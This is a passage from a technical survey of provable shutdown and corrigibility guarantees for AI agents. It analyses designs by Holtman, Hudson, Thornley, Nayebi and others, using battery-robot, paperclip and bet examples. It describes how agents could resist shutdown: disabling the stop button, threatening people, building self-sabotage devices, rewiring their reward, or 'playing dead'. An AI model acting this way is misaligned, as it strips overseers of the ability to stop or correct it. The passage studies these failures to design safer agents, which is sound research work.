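Freezing the signal, as in the terminal design, removes most of the problem. The planner then predicts only what happens when the robot works with the button up, and the record contains many examples of that. But x may contain a copy of the signal's information, such as a camera image of a person's hand on the button. The path theorem still holds for the signal, but the copy in x remains on a path to value.

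The same thing happens if a press also cuts power to the motors. An accurate model then predicts that the robot can't work after a press, no matter how the planner's code treats the signal. Deleting the stop is simple only when it happens in software, between the planner and the motors. For a hardware switch, somebody also has to remove the power cut from the model.

The earlier methods also depend on predicting what happens after someone presses the button and it fails. *Indifference utility functions* uses the average utility after such a press, and Orseau and Armstrong require that some interruptions not take effect. If the button sometimes fails, the agent can learn what happens next, but shutdown is no longer guaranteed.

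### What the people in the plan do

The planning world contains predictions of people as well as machines. In Holtman's example, a paperclip agent considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. The model may predict that the threat works better if the agent first blocks access to the stop button, since the people in the plan would otherwise use it. The best plan then includes blocking the button, and the agent blocks the real button when it carries out that plan.

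This is consistent with the path theorem. The path to value runs from the agent's decision, through people's access to the button and their response to the threat, to the reward. If people always reach the button first in the predicted futures, the incentive disappears. If they don't, the plan may yield enough value to exceed U_max and trigger a stop. Holtman accepts that otherwise the agent has become unsafe.

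Deleting the stop button from the agent's planning world can also change what the agent predicts people will do. Holtman describes simulations in which the people in the planning world attack the agent because their input terminal doesn't work. Real people have a working terminal and might have no reason to attack, but the agent still acts on a plan made for a world where people attack it.

Engineers who can read the world model can edit more than the button. Holtman suggests giving the people in the planning world powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose a fight and doesn't start one. But this could make the agent with the terminal more dangerous, because the people in its planning world may start the fight themselves. The edit also requires a model in which engineers can find people and weapons, whereas freezing the signal requires only one labelled slot.

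Deleting the signal does not prevent learning errors or unsafe exploration, which Holtman also lists. For example, a robot whose model treats the battery as a spare part can still disable its button. Deleting the signal also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its own computer or building other agents that nobody can stop, which Holtman treats as further problems.

### Holtman's 2019 proof

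The earlier design keeps the button in the plan and pays the agent when somebody presses it. Let V_N be what the agent would earn from that point on with its normal reward function, and V_S what it will earn with the one that applies after a press. At the moment of the press, Holtman adds a correction of V_N − V_S, so the total from then on is

V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N

For the battery robot, the correction is again 20. In the car factory, an agent with this correction did not lobby at any level of lobbying power shown, from 0.2 to 5 steps of delay per action.

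Holtman proves that until the press, the agent acts exactly like one that has only the normal reward function. From the press onward, it acts exactly like one that has only the other reward function. The later part holds because the correction is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action, so it can't favour one action over another. The earlier part holds because a press leaves the agent with V_N, the same as carrying on. The proof has three conditions:

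- **C1:** in every state, the action the agent chooses is certain to leave its reward function unchanged. This must also hold for agents that have only the normal function or only the one for after a press.
- **C2:** the rewards do not depend on which of these functions is installed in the agent.
- **C3:** what happens next in the world does not depend on which of them is installed either.

The proof substitutes equal terms and never uses the transition function's predictions. Holtman argues that it therefore also covers an agent with a learned, imperfect model, as long as the model's predictions are consistent enough to meet the conditions. For such an agent, C3 is a condition on the learned model, and it can fail in a strange way.

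Suppose the agent builds a device that inspects its computer and slows down electric car production if it finds only the after-press function. The device never acts, because the agent always has the combined function. But to compute V_S, the agent models a version of itself that has only the after-press function, and in that model the device does act. This lowers V_S, which raises the correction, so the agent gains. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In Holtman's simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Shielding the computer against such devices would not fully solve the problem, because an agent with a flawed model of physics might predict that the device works anyway.

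An improved version of the correction keeps the combined function installed in those simulations, so the device has nothing to detect. Its proof needs only a condition like C1. Holtman shows that this condition can also fail, using an example in which a cat offers the agent petrol cars if the agent deletes its own correction. The agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. Holtman concludes that "no agent design can be corrigible in every possible universe."

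C1 is also a poor interface condition. It concerns what the planner would choose in every state the model can represent, so checking it means analysing the planner and the model together, which a generic proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Even when all the conditions hold, the proof doesn't show that the agent leaves the button alone. For that, Holtman relies on making the button take a lot of resources to press or disable.

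### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson offers a way to convert almost any goal into one that doesn't resist correction. Each action now includes a choice to accept or reject any update that people send through the proper channel, and a shutdown counts as an update. Rejecting is free and always works. Let Q(s, a, reject) be the total reward that the original goal would bring if the agent took action a in state s and rejected updates. The new reward for taking a is

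Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

where δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so it has no stake in keeping its goal for later. For the battery robot, with δ = 1, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, reject | 30 | 30 |
| Work, accept | 20 | 31 |
| Take the battery, reject | 26 | 26 |
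| Take the battery, accept | 26 | 27 |

Under the original goal, the robot works and ignores the stop request. Since ignoring the request has no penalty, disabling the button would be wasted effort. The new goal keeps that preference for working but makes accepting the request slightly better than rejecting it, so the robot works and stops when asked.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to avoiding updates. A second condition ensures that the agent loses no performance before the first update. It requires that the agent's actions have the same effects whatever its goal is, except that an update may sometimes fail to take effect. This condition resembles Holtman's C3, but Hudson needs it only for the performance result.

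The values of Q usually have to come from a learned estimate. Hudson points out that if the same estimate is used for accepting and rejecting, the two rewards always differ by exactly δ, so the agent prefers to accept however inaccurate the estimate is. This result covers only the choice between accepting and rejecting.

The choice between working and taking the battery still depends on the estimate. If the estimated probability that the robot will be stopped even after rejecting the request is f, then working and rejecting is worth 30 − 10f, because half of all runs include a press and a stop reduces the value by 20. When f is above 0.4, this is less than 26, so the robot takes the battery and accepts all updates. The estimate must therefore correctly predict that rejection works. To keep it accurate, Hudson suggests letting the agent's rejections take effect with some small probability,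 which again means that people sometimes can't stop it.

Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a proper shutdown signal 90% of the time, and it could press a button to disable the tile. With the transformed goal, the agent accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of 64 training runs. Agents trained in other ways accepted it less than 10% of the time. One group could not reject shutdown, much like a robot with only the one-line response check. When the proper tile was the only one active, these agents disabled it in about 80% of runs. The experiments didn't involve language models or a separate planner with a learned world model.

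Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same when proper signals could no longer change its goal. A robot that takes the battery because it is worth 12 has a corrigible goal by this definition, since it would take the battery either way. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage actions that block updates when the agent loses nothing by taking them, and so recommends making the agent lose something if it disrupts the signals. Raising δ would not stop the robot from taking the battery, because taking the battery and accepting is worth 32 + δ, which is always more than the 30 + δ from working and accepting.

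## Ranking shutdown above the task

When the battery is worth 12, the indifferent planners all take it, because they place no value on a working button. Making the planner value the button so highly that no amount of work can outweigh it could fix this, but three impossibility results show why an ordinary reward function has trouble doing so. These are also generic proofs, since each covers a whole class of world models at once, but their conclusions are negative.

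### Agents act on their preferences about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent with three options. It can leave its shutdown button alone and expect a press with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. The options differ only in these probabilities, which are the agent's own beliefs and so come from its world model. The theorem holds even if that model is wrong.

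Write P for what the agent expects to follow a press, and U for what it expects if nobody presses the button. Its options are then:

- Prevent: P with probability f, otherwise U
- Leave: P with probability g, otherwise U
- Cause: P with probability h, otherwise U

The key premise is that an agent that prefers U to P also prefers a higher chance of U. Such an agent always tries to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers P always tries to cause it. The proof also assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead and has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available. The agent must also not care about shifting probability between outcomes it is indifferent between, or about whether it has tampered with the button.

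This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between P and U, but another theorem shows that such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so it has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

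Thornley also covers cases where tampering reduces the agent's immediate reward. Suppose the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down, and will sometimes accept a little less reward now for more later. When it would accept that trade, it prefers carrying on with the trade to carrying on without it, and so, by transitivity, prefers the trade to shutting down. An agent that prefers shutdown will likewise give up some reward to bring it about. More patient agents will give up more. The battery robot does this when it gives up work in step 1 to take the battery.

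Thorstad objects that this argument leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to stop. The request gives the agent new information, so the agent may then prefer P. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it tampers with the button after a request, which contradicts one of Thornley's premises.

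This is a good reply to the claim Thorstad disputes, that most capable agents will resist shutdown. It helps less with a proof for every model, because such a proof fails if even one model meets the interface and treats a button press as uninformative. We could require the model to predict worse outcomes after an ignored shutdown request, but an accurate model would fail that condition whenever people press the button for poor reasons.

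### Four bets in a circle

A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that two natural requirements conflict:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one that is worth more on average.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action is worth more than another when someone presses the button, and also worth more when nobody does, the agent prefers it.

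The original example involves two countries at war and a courier who carries bets. The version below follows a commenter's suggestion and uses shutdown instead. An agent can behave alarmingly, which makes a press of the shutdown button 90% likely, or reassuringly, which makes it 10% likely. The agent also bets on whether the button will be pressed, and pays a fee of 0.1 if it bets on the more likely outcome.

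| Action | Worth if pressed | Worth if not pressed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarming, bet on no press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: alarming, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| C: reassuring, bet on a press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D: reassuring, bet on no press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer B to A and D to C, since the two options in each pair have the same press probability. Weak indifference requires it to prefer C to B and A to D, since the first option in each pair is worth 0.1 more whatever happens. The agent must therefore have cyclic preferences, with B preferred to A, C to B, D to C and A to D.

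According to the post, a case like this exists for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so every solution to the shutdown problem must break one of the two requirements. The corrected agent that Soares and colleagues analysed breaks the sane pure bets requirement. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is nearly certain.

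The commenter doubts that we should want sane pure bets. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful studies that people agree to or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Both plans leave almost no chance that anyone presses the shutdown button, and the virus works sooner, so the requirement favours the virus. This objection seems fair, but an agent that makes absurd bets about the button would not be very useful either.

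### A reward the agent can replace

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the Soares desiderata across a certain class of environments. The agent may see only part of its environment, and it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Every environment in the class contains:

- an action OFF, after which the reward is zero for ever;
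- an action REWIRE, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the normal maximum;
- some states that people consider catastrophic but that still earn a positive reward.

OFF is worth 0, so the agent avoids it whenever another action is worth more. REWIRE is worth more than any honest plan. For example, if normal rewards go up to 10, the constant is 21, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, then REWIRE is worth 210 and honest work is worth at most 100. For the catastrophic states, the proof places a very high reward in a state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, so the best plan goes through it.

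The proposition excludes only naive reward maximisers and leaves open whether a better single number would work. Its proof fixes the reward after OFF at zero, so it does not cover methods like Armstrong's, which reward the agent for a stop. The proof also assumes that the agent counts the replaced rewards at face value. Holtman's agent, which judges the future by its present reward function, would gain nothing from REWIRE.

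### No preference about length

Thornley's theorem about rare exceptions depends on the agent having complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. Such an agent would have preferences only between runs that last the same number of steps before shutdown. It might prefer five paperclips to four if both runs last ten steps, but it would have no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run. In this paper, having a preference means always choosing the same option, and lacking one means choosing at random.

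Lacking a preference in this way is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between pistachio and mint ice cream would switch to mint if it came with chocolate chips. But someone can have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chips, while preferring mint with chips to plain mint. Under Thornley's proposal, no improvement to a long run, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one, so nobody has to calculate a compensating reward that balances the two exactly.

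Real choices usually change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley therefore adds the assumption that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't pay to shift probability between them. A customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the seller to bias it. From this, Thornley derives a property called neutrality:

**If two options give positive probability to the same lengths, and one is at least as good at every length and better at some length, the agent chooses that one.**

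To prove this, Thornley divides each option into one part for each length. The agent has no preference between parts of different lengths, so it won't sacrifice anything to move probability from one length to another. It therefore prefers an option that is at least as good at every length and better at one, however that option distributes probability across the lengths.

In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip:

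| | Short run | Long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

For the battery robot, a run lasts one step if somebody stops it and three steps otherwise. If the battery is worth 6, working earns 10 in a short run and 30 in a long one, while taking the battery earns 6 and 26. A neutral robot therefore works, whatever press probability its model predicts. If the battery is worth 12, taking it earns 2 more than working at both lengths, so the robot takes it. Thornley's theorem about shutdown doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that resisting shutdown always reduces what the agent earns.

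The original robot example has a further problem, because the model predicts that nobody can stop the robot once the battery is gone, so a short run then has probability zero. The two options no longer have the same possible run lengths, so neutrality does not apply and the robot chooses between them at random, even if the battery is worth only 6. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any length probability zero, because no evidence could later raise that probability.

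For a learned model, this has to be a condition on the model's interface. A small program around the model can add the missing short runs by cutting off a few predicted futures early. Adding missing long runs is harder, because the model must predict what happens when a press fails.

Neutrality also allows the agent to cause a button press in some cases. The agent described earlier can build an arm that presses its button whenever a coin lands tails. A long run is worth about 10 if it builds the arm and 5 if it only watches the coin. If a stopped agent earns nothing, the short runs are equally good, so a neutral agent builds the arm. We derived this from the definition of neutrality, and Soares and colleagues found the same gap in their corrected agent.

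Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he keeps the money. Thornley discusses similar arguments and replies that they fail only for people who prefer one of the outcomes, such as staying out of jail, whereas the agent has no preference about how long it runs before shutdown.

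That answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but the agent may still do less useful work. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can extend a game from two steps to five by moving onto a button. Neutral agents randomise between the two lengths, however many coins the extra steps would bring. If running out of power is a shutdown in the battery robot's model, a neutral robot won't use a step to recharge. Among the four bets, a neutral agent chooses A or C, which average 0.1, over B or D, which average 0.8.

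Incomplete preferences may also leave an agent open to a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. He suggests training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and preventing them from remembering their earlier choices, so that they learn to randomise. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds, where the agents learned to randomise between lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible at each length.

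### Shutdown first, task second

An agent with lexicographic preferences compares options by their most important value first and considers the next value only to break a tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains when an agent needs such a ranking. Standard utility theory uses a single number to represent preferences that meet four conditions. One condition, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that meet the other three conditions can always be represented by a list of numbers compared in order.

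Continuity fails if we treat one outcome as infinitely bad. Shakerinava and colleagues propose a "Safety First" condition, under which a gamble with any chance of that outcome is worse than every safe option. No single number can represent such preferences.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies this to shutdown. If a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task, total utility is the sum of a task part and a shutdown part. The shutdown part must depend on what the person has just asked for, because otherwise it always favours stopping or always favours carrying on. But a bonus for obeying the current instruction can be too small. For example, if obeying is worth 100, a robot with eleven steps of work left, worth 10 each, would prefer to evade shutdown. The paper therefore gives the shutdown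 instruction priority over any amount of task utility.

Strict priority suits a generic guarantee because, unlike a finite bonus, it doesn't require us to know the largest total any model can predict. But giving an instruction priority doesn't help if the robot prevents the instruction from arriving. In the battery case, the planner has to rank the button itself above the task.

Let q(a) be the model's probability that the button will work after action a. The planner picks the best action for the task from those with the highest q. It follows that, for every model and every reward function, the planner never chooses an action if another has a higher q. If the model is accurate and the battery is worth 12, q is 1 for working and 0 for taking the battery, so the robot works.

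However, the task matters only when two actions have exactly the same q, and learned predictions are rarely exactly equal. If the model predicts a q of 0.99998 for working and 0.99999 for standing still, the robot stands still forever. We can treat values within 0.001 of each other as equal, and Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that allows similar slack. But the losses can add up. If each step multiplies the chance that the button works by 0.999, that chance falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

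### Five utilities in one sum

Nayebi ranks five utilities in a one-round game. The assistant can act immediately, which disables its off-switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve the action or turn the assistant off. It can send the person messages as well.

| Utility | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Whether the assistant waits | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
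| U₂, switch preservation | Change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | Whether every sentence the assistant sends is true | +1 or −1 |
| U₄, low impact | Average change in other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, task | How well the task goes | −B to B |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive, each is larger than the next, and they meet three conditions:

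- W1: α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- W2: α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅

Here c_min is the mildest impact penalty an action can receive, apart from no penalty at all.

Theorem 1 states that every policy that maximises this sum always waits, leaves the predicted chance of a working switch unchanged, sends only true messages and incurs no impact penalty. Such a policy does the task as well as possible within those constraints.

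The proof replaces one kind of bad behaviour at a time. If a policy sometimes acts without waiting, the proof changes it to wait instead. Waiting scores at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅, while acting at once scores at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. The change therefore improves the score by at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is positive by W1, so the original policy was not optimal. Similar replacements remove lies, using W2, and impact penalties, using W3.

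This sum is a single number, which Nayebi's own proposition might seem to rule out. A revised version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in 2026, argues that the proposition doesn't apply, because the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate the task. That is only partly convincing, since a sum can imitate a strict ranking only if the task utility is bounded and the penalties cannot be arbitrarily small. If B is 1 and the mildest penalty is 0.001, α₄ has to be more than 2,000 times α₅. The revision suggests rounding penalties up to fixed steps, which avoids tiny penalties. But this assistant would also choose REWIRE if REWIRE offered more than twice the largest possible sum and the assistant counted the replaced rewards.

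### What the error bound covers

Theorem 2 allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the planner. Let ε_model be the largest difference between the learned sum and the true one in any possible history of the game. Let ε_ctrl be how far the planner's policy falls short of the best one. The weights determine three safety margins:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

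The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or incurs an impact penalty is then at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

Suppose B = 1, c_min = −0.5 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so C = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16, which allows a failure in about one round in six.

Larger weights reduce the bound, but they also magnify any error in the individual utilities, which offsets part of the reduction. Weights of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1 bring C down to about 0.39, which would cut the bound to 0.02 if the errors stayed the same. If each utility is as inaccurate as before, ε_model rises to about 0.038 and the bound is 0.064.

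Achieving even 0.01 would be hard. The paper's abstract gives the result for mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. If the learned truthfulness score rates a lie as true in a single history, U₃ is off by 2 there and the sum is off by 12. The bound then exceeds 150, which is useless for a probability. A learned lie detector that is right 99.9% of the time therefore doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

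The name ε_model is also misleading here, because the term measures errors in the utilities, not in the world model's predictions. U₂ depends on the assistant's beliefs about the switch. If those beliefs are wrong but the assistant calculates U₂ from them correctly, ε_model is zero.

### A button that works only in the model

The weight α₂ appears in none of the conditions or margins. Switch preservation comes instead from an assumption in the proof, "Waiting never disables the switch." Once the assistant always waits, this assumption is enough to preserve the switch, so the theorem would hold even if we deleted U₂.

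But waiting in this game means proposing an action, which the assistant carries out if the person agrees. Suppose the battery robot proposes to collect a spare part, and the person agrees without knowing which part it means. The robot has waited, as the theorem requires, and then it takes the battery out of the button. This makes no difference in a game that ends after one round, but if the robot keeps working, the person may need the button later. Nayebi's version for many rounds therefore explicitly forbids disabling the switch, but the assistant still has to predict which actions would disable it.

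So U₂ has to do the work after all. Consider a planner that ranks only U₂ and the task, with a battery worth 12:

| What the model predicts if the robot takes the battery | U₂ for taking it | Task: work first | Task: take the battery | Choice | Real button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button stops working | −1 | 20 | 32 | Work | Works |
| The button still works | 0 | 20 | 22 | Battery | Dead |

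With the accurate model, the ranking protects the button even though taking the battery would bring in 12 more. If the model represents the battery as a spare part, taking it gets a perfect score for switch preservation. Increasing α₂ would make no difference, because it would be multiplied by zero.

The 2026 revision improves the definition of U₂. It defines shutdown as a state in which the agent itself is off, so the switch no longer counts as working by definition. It also compares each action's predicted outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing, rather than with the present, as in the 2025 version. This avoids penalising the agent for changes it didn't cause, but it discourages repairs. Suppose the button's battery is about to run out and the agent could replace it. If the agent does nothing, the button will stop working, so replacing the battery counts as a change and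 receives a penalty of −1. Under the 2025 definition, the agent would receive the penalty for letting the battery run out.

The revision suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would happen if the agent did nothing. That makes the comparison harder for the agent to manipulate, but it doesn't fix the spare-part model. The monitor correctly predicts that the button will work if the robot does nothing, and the robot's model wrongly predicts that the button will also work if the robot takes the battery, so the two predictions match. To catch the mistake, a monitor would also have to predict the effects of the robot's actions.

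Suppose the model's predicted chance q that the button will work is within η of the true chance for every available action. A planner that ranks q above the task then chooses an action whose true chance is at most 2η below the best available, because the model can overrate the chosen action by at most η and underrate the best one by at most η. With η = 0.01, the shortfall is at most two percentage points per decision. For the spare-part model, η is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

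## Proving it for a set of models that contains the real one

The spare-part model goes wrong because it assigns a probability of 1 to something nobody has checked. If nobody knows what taking the battery does, the model could instead give a range, from 0 to 1, for the chance that the button still works afterwards. A planner that prepares for the lowest number in that range leaves the battery alone. Such a planner needs a set of models that includes the correct one and a proof that covers the whole set, rather than a single correct model.

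### One calculation for infinitely many cases

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of such proofs in 1977 and called it abstract interpretation. It lets us prove facts about a program for every possible input without running the program on each one.

The method replaces exact values with descriptions, such as intervals. Concretisation, written γ, turns a description into the set of values it stands for, so γ([2, 5]) is every number from 2 to 5. Abstraction goes the other way and gives the tightest description that covers a set, so {2, 3, 5} becomes [2, 5]. The analysis then carries intervals through the program in place of numbers, as *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* explains. Each operation f needs an abstract version f♯ that is sound:

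if x is in γ(a), then f(x) is in γ(f♯(a))

In other words, the new description must include every possible result. If f doubles a number, f♯ turns [2, 5] into [4, 10]. A chain of sound steps is also sound, so if the program fails only when the result is 12, one calculation is enough to prove that no input between 2 and 5 makes it fail.

A sound analysis can still be imprecise. If x is between 2 and 5, interval subtraction gives [−3, 3] for x − x, although the answer is always 0. This imprecision can cause false alarms, but a sound analysis can't miss a real failure.

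To bound a value that a loop keeps updating, a proof needs an interval that the value never leaves. Suppose a motor's temperature starts between 0 and 20 and changes from t to t/2 + 10 at each step. After one step it is between 10 and 20, inside the starting range, so it stays between 0 and 20 however long the robot runs.

Descriptions can include probabilities too. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024) covers programs whose operations occasionally fail. In one example, a loop counts up in threes, and the analysis gives a final value of 12 with probability about 0.998, which is the product of 23 factors, each slightly below one.

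### When we know a probability only roughly

Here we describe a whole world model with a table of intervals, one for each transition probability. The table stands for every model whose probabilities lie inside its intervals. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines such a table, called an interval Markov chain, as a space of ordinary Markov chains. An adversary picks the actual probabilities, which must stay within the intervals and add up to one. The chance of a good outcome under the adversary's worst choice is a lower bound for every model in the space.

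Because probabilities must add up to one, we can sometimes narrow an interval without changing the set of permitted probabilities. Suppose the table gives a probability between 0.99 and 1 that the button works, and between 0 and 0.5 that it breaks. The button can break with probability at most 0.01, so we can lower the table's upper limit from 0.5 to 0.01. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) describes this tightening.

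With more than two outcomes, we can find the worst case by sorting them from worst to best. Suppose that after some action the button works with probability 0.6 to 0.9, works only weakly with probability 0.05 to 0.3, and is dead with probability 0 to 0.2. We first give each outcome its minimum, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. We then raise the worst outcome to its maximum before moving to the next, so "dead" gets 0.2 and "weak" gets the other 0.15. In the worst case, the button works with probability 0.6, works weakly with probability 0.2, and is dead with probability 0.2.

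*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this kind of ordering for models with actions, and merges many detailed states into a few abstract ones. It proves that the worst-case value of an abstract state is never higher than the true value of any detailed state it stands for. It also proves that the probabilities that give this worst-case value belong to a model the table allows.

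### The robot with an untested battery

Suppose each step of work keeps the button functional with probability between 0.99 and 1. As before, 300 trials without a failure would support that lower limit. Nobody has tried taking the battery, so the interval for that action is 0 to 1.

In the worst case, the button works after three steps of work with probability

0.99³ ≈ 0.970

and after any plan that includes taking the battery with probability 0. If the planner may choose only plans with a worst case of at least 0.95, it has to leave the battery alone, whether the battery is worth 12 or 12 million.

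The planner can still use its learned model to choose among the permitted plans. If that model treats the battery as a spare part, the planner would choose taking it over working, but the rule has already excluded that option. The bound holds for every reward function, even if the learned model is wrong or changes after every step. We derived this generic guarantee from the interval method. It places almost no conditions on the learned model because the condition now applies to the table, which must contain the real world.

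According to *Approximate Abstractions*, the adversary may choose new probabilities every time the system visits a state. The bound therefore also covers a world that changes while the robot works, perhaps because the floor gets wet, as long as the probabilities stay within their intervals. But this freedom also means that a test result doesn't limit the adversary's later choices by itself. If a supervised test shows that the button still works without the battery, the adversary can choose 0 the next time unless somebody uses the result to narrow the interval.

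### Safe plans that the worst case forbids

The same rule also forbids plans that would do no harm:

| Plan | What the table says | Worst case after three steps | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work three times, after 300 clean trials | 0.99 to 1 per step | 0.970 | Yes |
| Work three times, after 29 clean trials | 0.9 to 1 per step | 0.729 | No |
| Take the button's battery, then work twice | Battery untested: 0 to 1 | 0 | No |
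| Take a spare from the shelf, then work twice | Spare untested: 0 to 1 | 0 | No |
| Replace the button's old battery, then work twice | Replacement untested: 0 to 1 | 0 | No |

Taking a spare battery is harmless and replacing the old one would help, but the robot isn't allowed to do either, because it can't do anything for the first time without supervision. If no plan passes, it has to stand still, and it can do even that only for a length of time that has been tested, since the button's battery may run down while it waits.

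Longer jobs make this worse. At 0.99 per step, the worst case falls below 0.95 at the sixth step. A job of 1,000 steps would need a lower limit of about 0.99995 per step, which takes some 58,000 trials without a failure. It would take less effort for a person to test the button after every fifth step, so that each stretch starts with a button known to work.

Sometimes the table is too coarse. If "take a battery" counts as one action, its interval has to include both 0, the chance for the button's battery, and 1, the chance for a battery on the shelf. Listing these as two actions lets the robot take the battery from the shelf. Verification tools can look for such splits automatically by examining the worst case that made a proof fail, and *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) cites several methods of this kind for probabilistic models.

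### Starting from one safe case

We could prove that an agent shuts down in one known setting and then work out how far the setting can change before the proof fails, rather than describing a set in advance. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna do this in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. They count an agent as safe if it reaches a shutdown state that it can't leave.

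Their first result concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. They measure the distance between a state s₁ in one model and a state s₂ in another by

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [ c_R |r₁(s₁, a) − r₂(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P₁(s₁, a), P₂(s₂, a)) ]

The first term compares the immediate rewards for action a. In the second, W is the least effort needed to turn one model's probabilities for the next state into the other's, where the effort of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. So d appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. The constants c_R and c_T add up to one and set how much the future counts. The distance between two whole models is the largest distance from any state in either model to the nearest state in the other. States at distance zero are bisimilar, which is the exact match that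 the theorem about planner types required.

Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in the known model shuts down within N steps on average. The theorem then gives some δ > 0 such that in any new model less than δ away from the known one, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. The theorem also requires every non-shutdown state in the new model to be more than √δ away from the shutdown states.

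That condition rules out what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. For example, a robot might have a sleep mode in which it does nothing but has a 0.001 chance of waking at each step. By this measure of distance, sleeping is almost the same as being off, so a tiny change to the model can send the robot into sleep mode instead of shutting it down. It then wakes after a thousand steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that when such a state exists, nearly optimal agents may never reach real shutdown, however small the change.

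Their second result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. The states are the network's internal representations of its inputs, and the policy must change smoothly as these move. For small enough changes in the setting, the probability of shutdown falls by at most B times the size of the change, where

B = (1 − λ)⁻¹ (1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹) × (number of shutdown states)

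and λ is close to 1 if the agent usually takes a long time to shut down. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, B is 110, so a change of 0.0001 costs at most 1.1 percentage points. With λ = 0.99, B is 10,100, and the same change could remove the entire guarantee. The size of the change is a sum over all states and actions, so even 0.0001 is very little for a large model.

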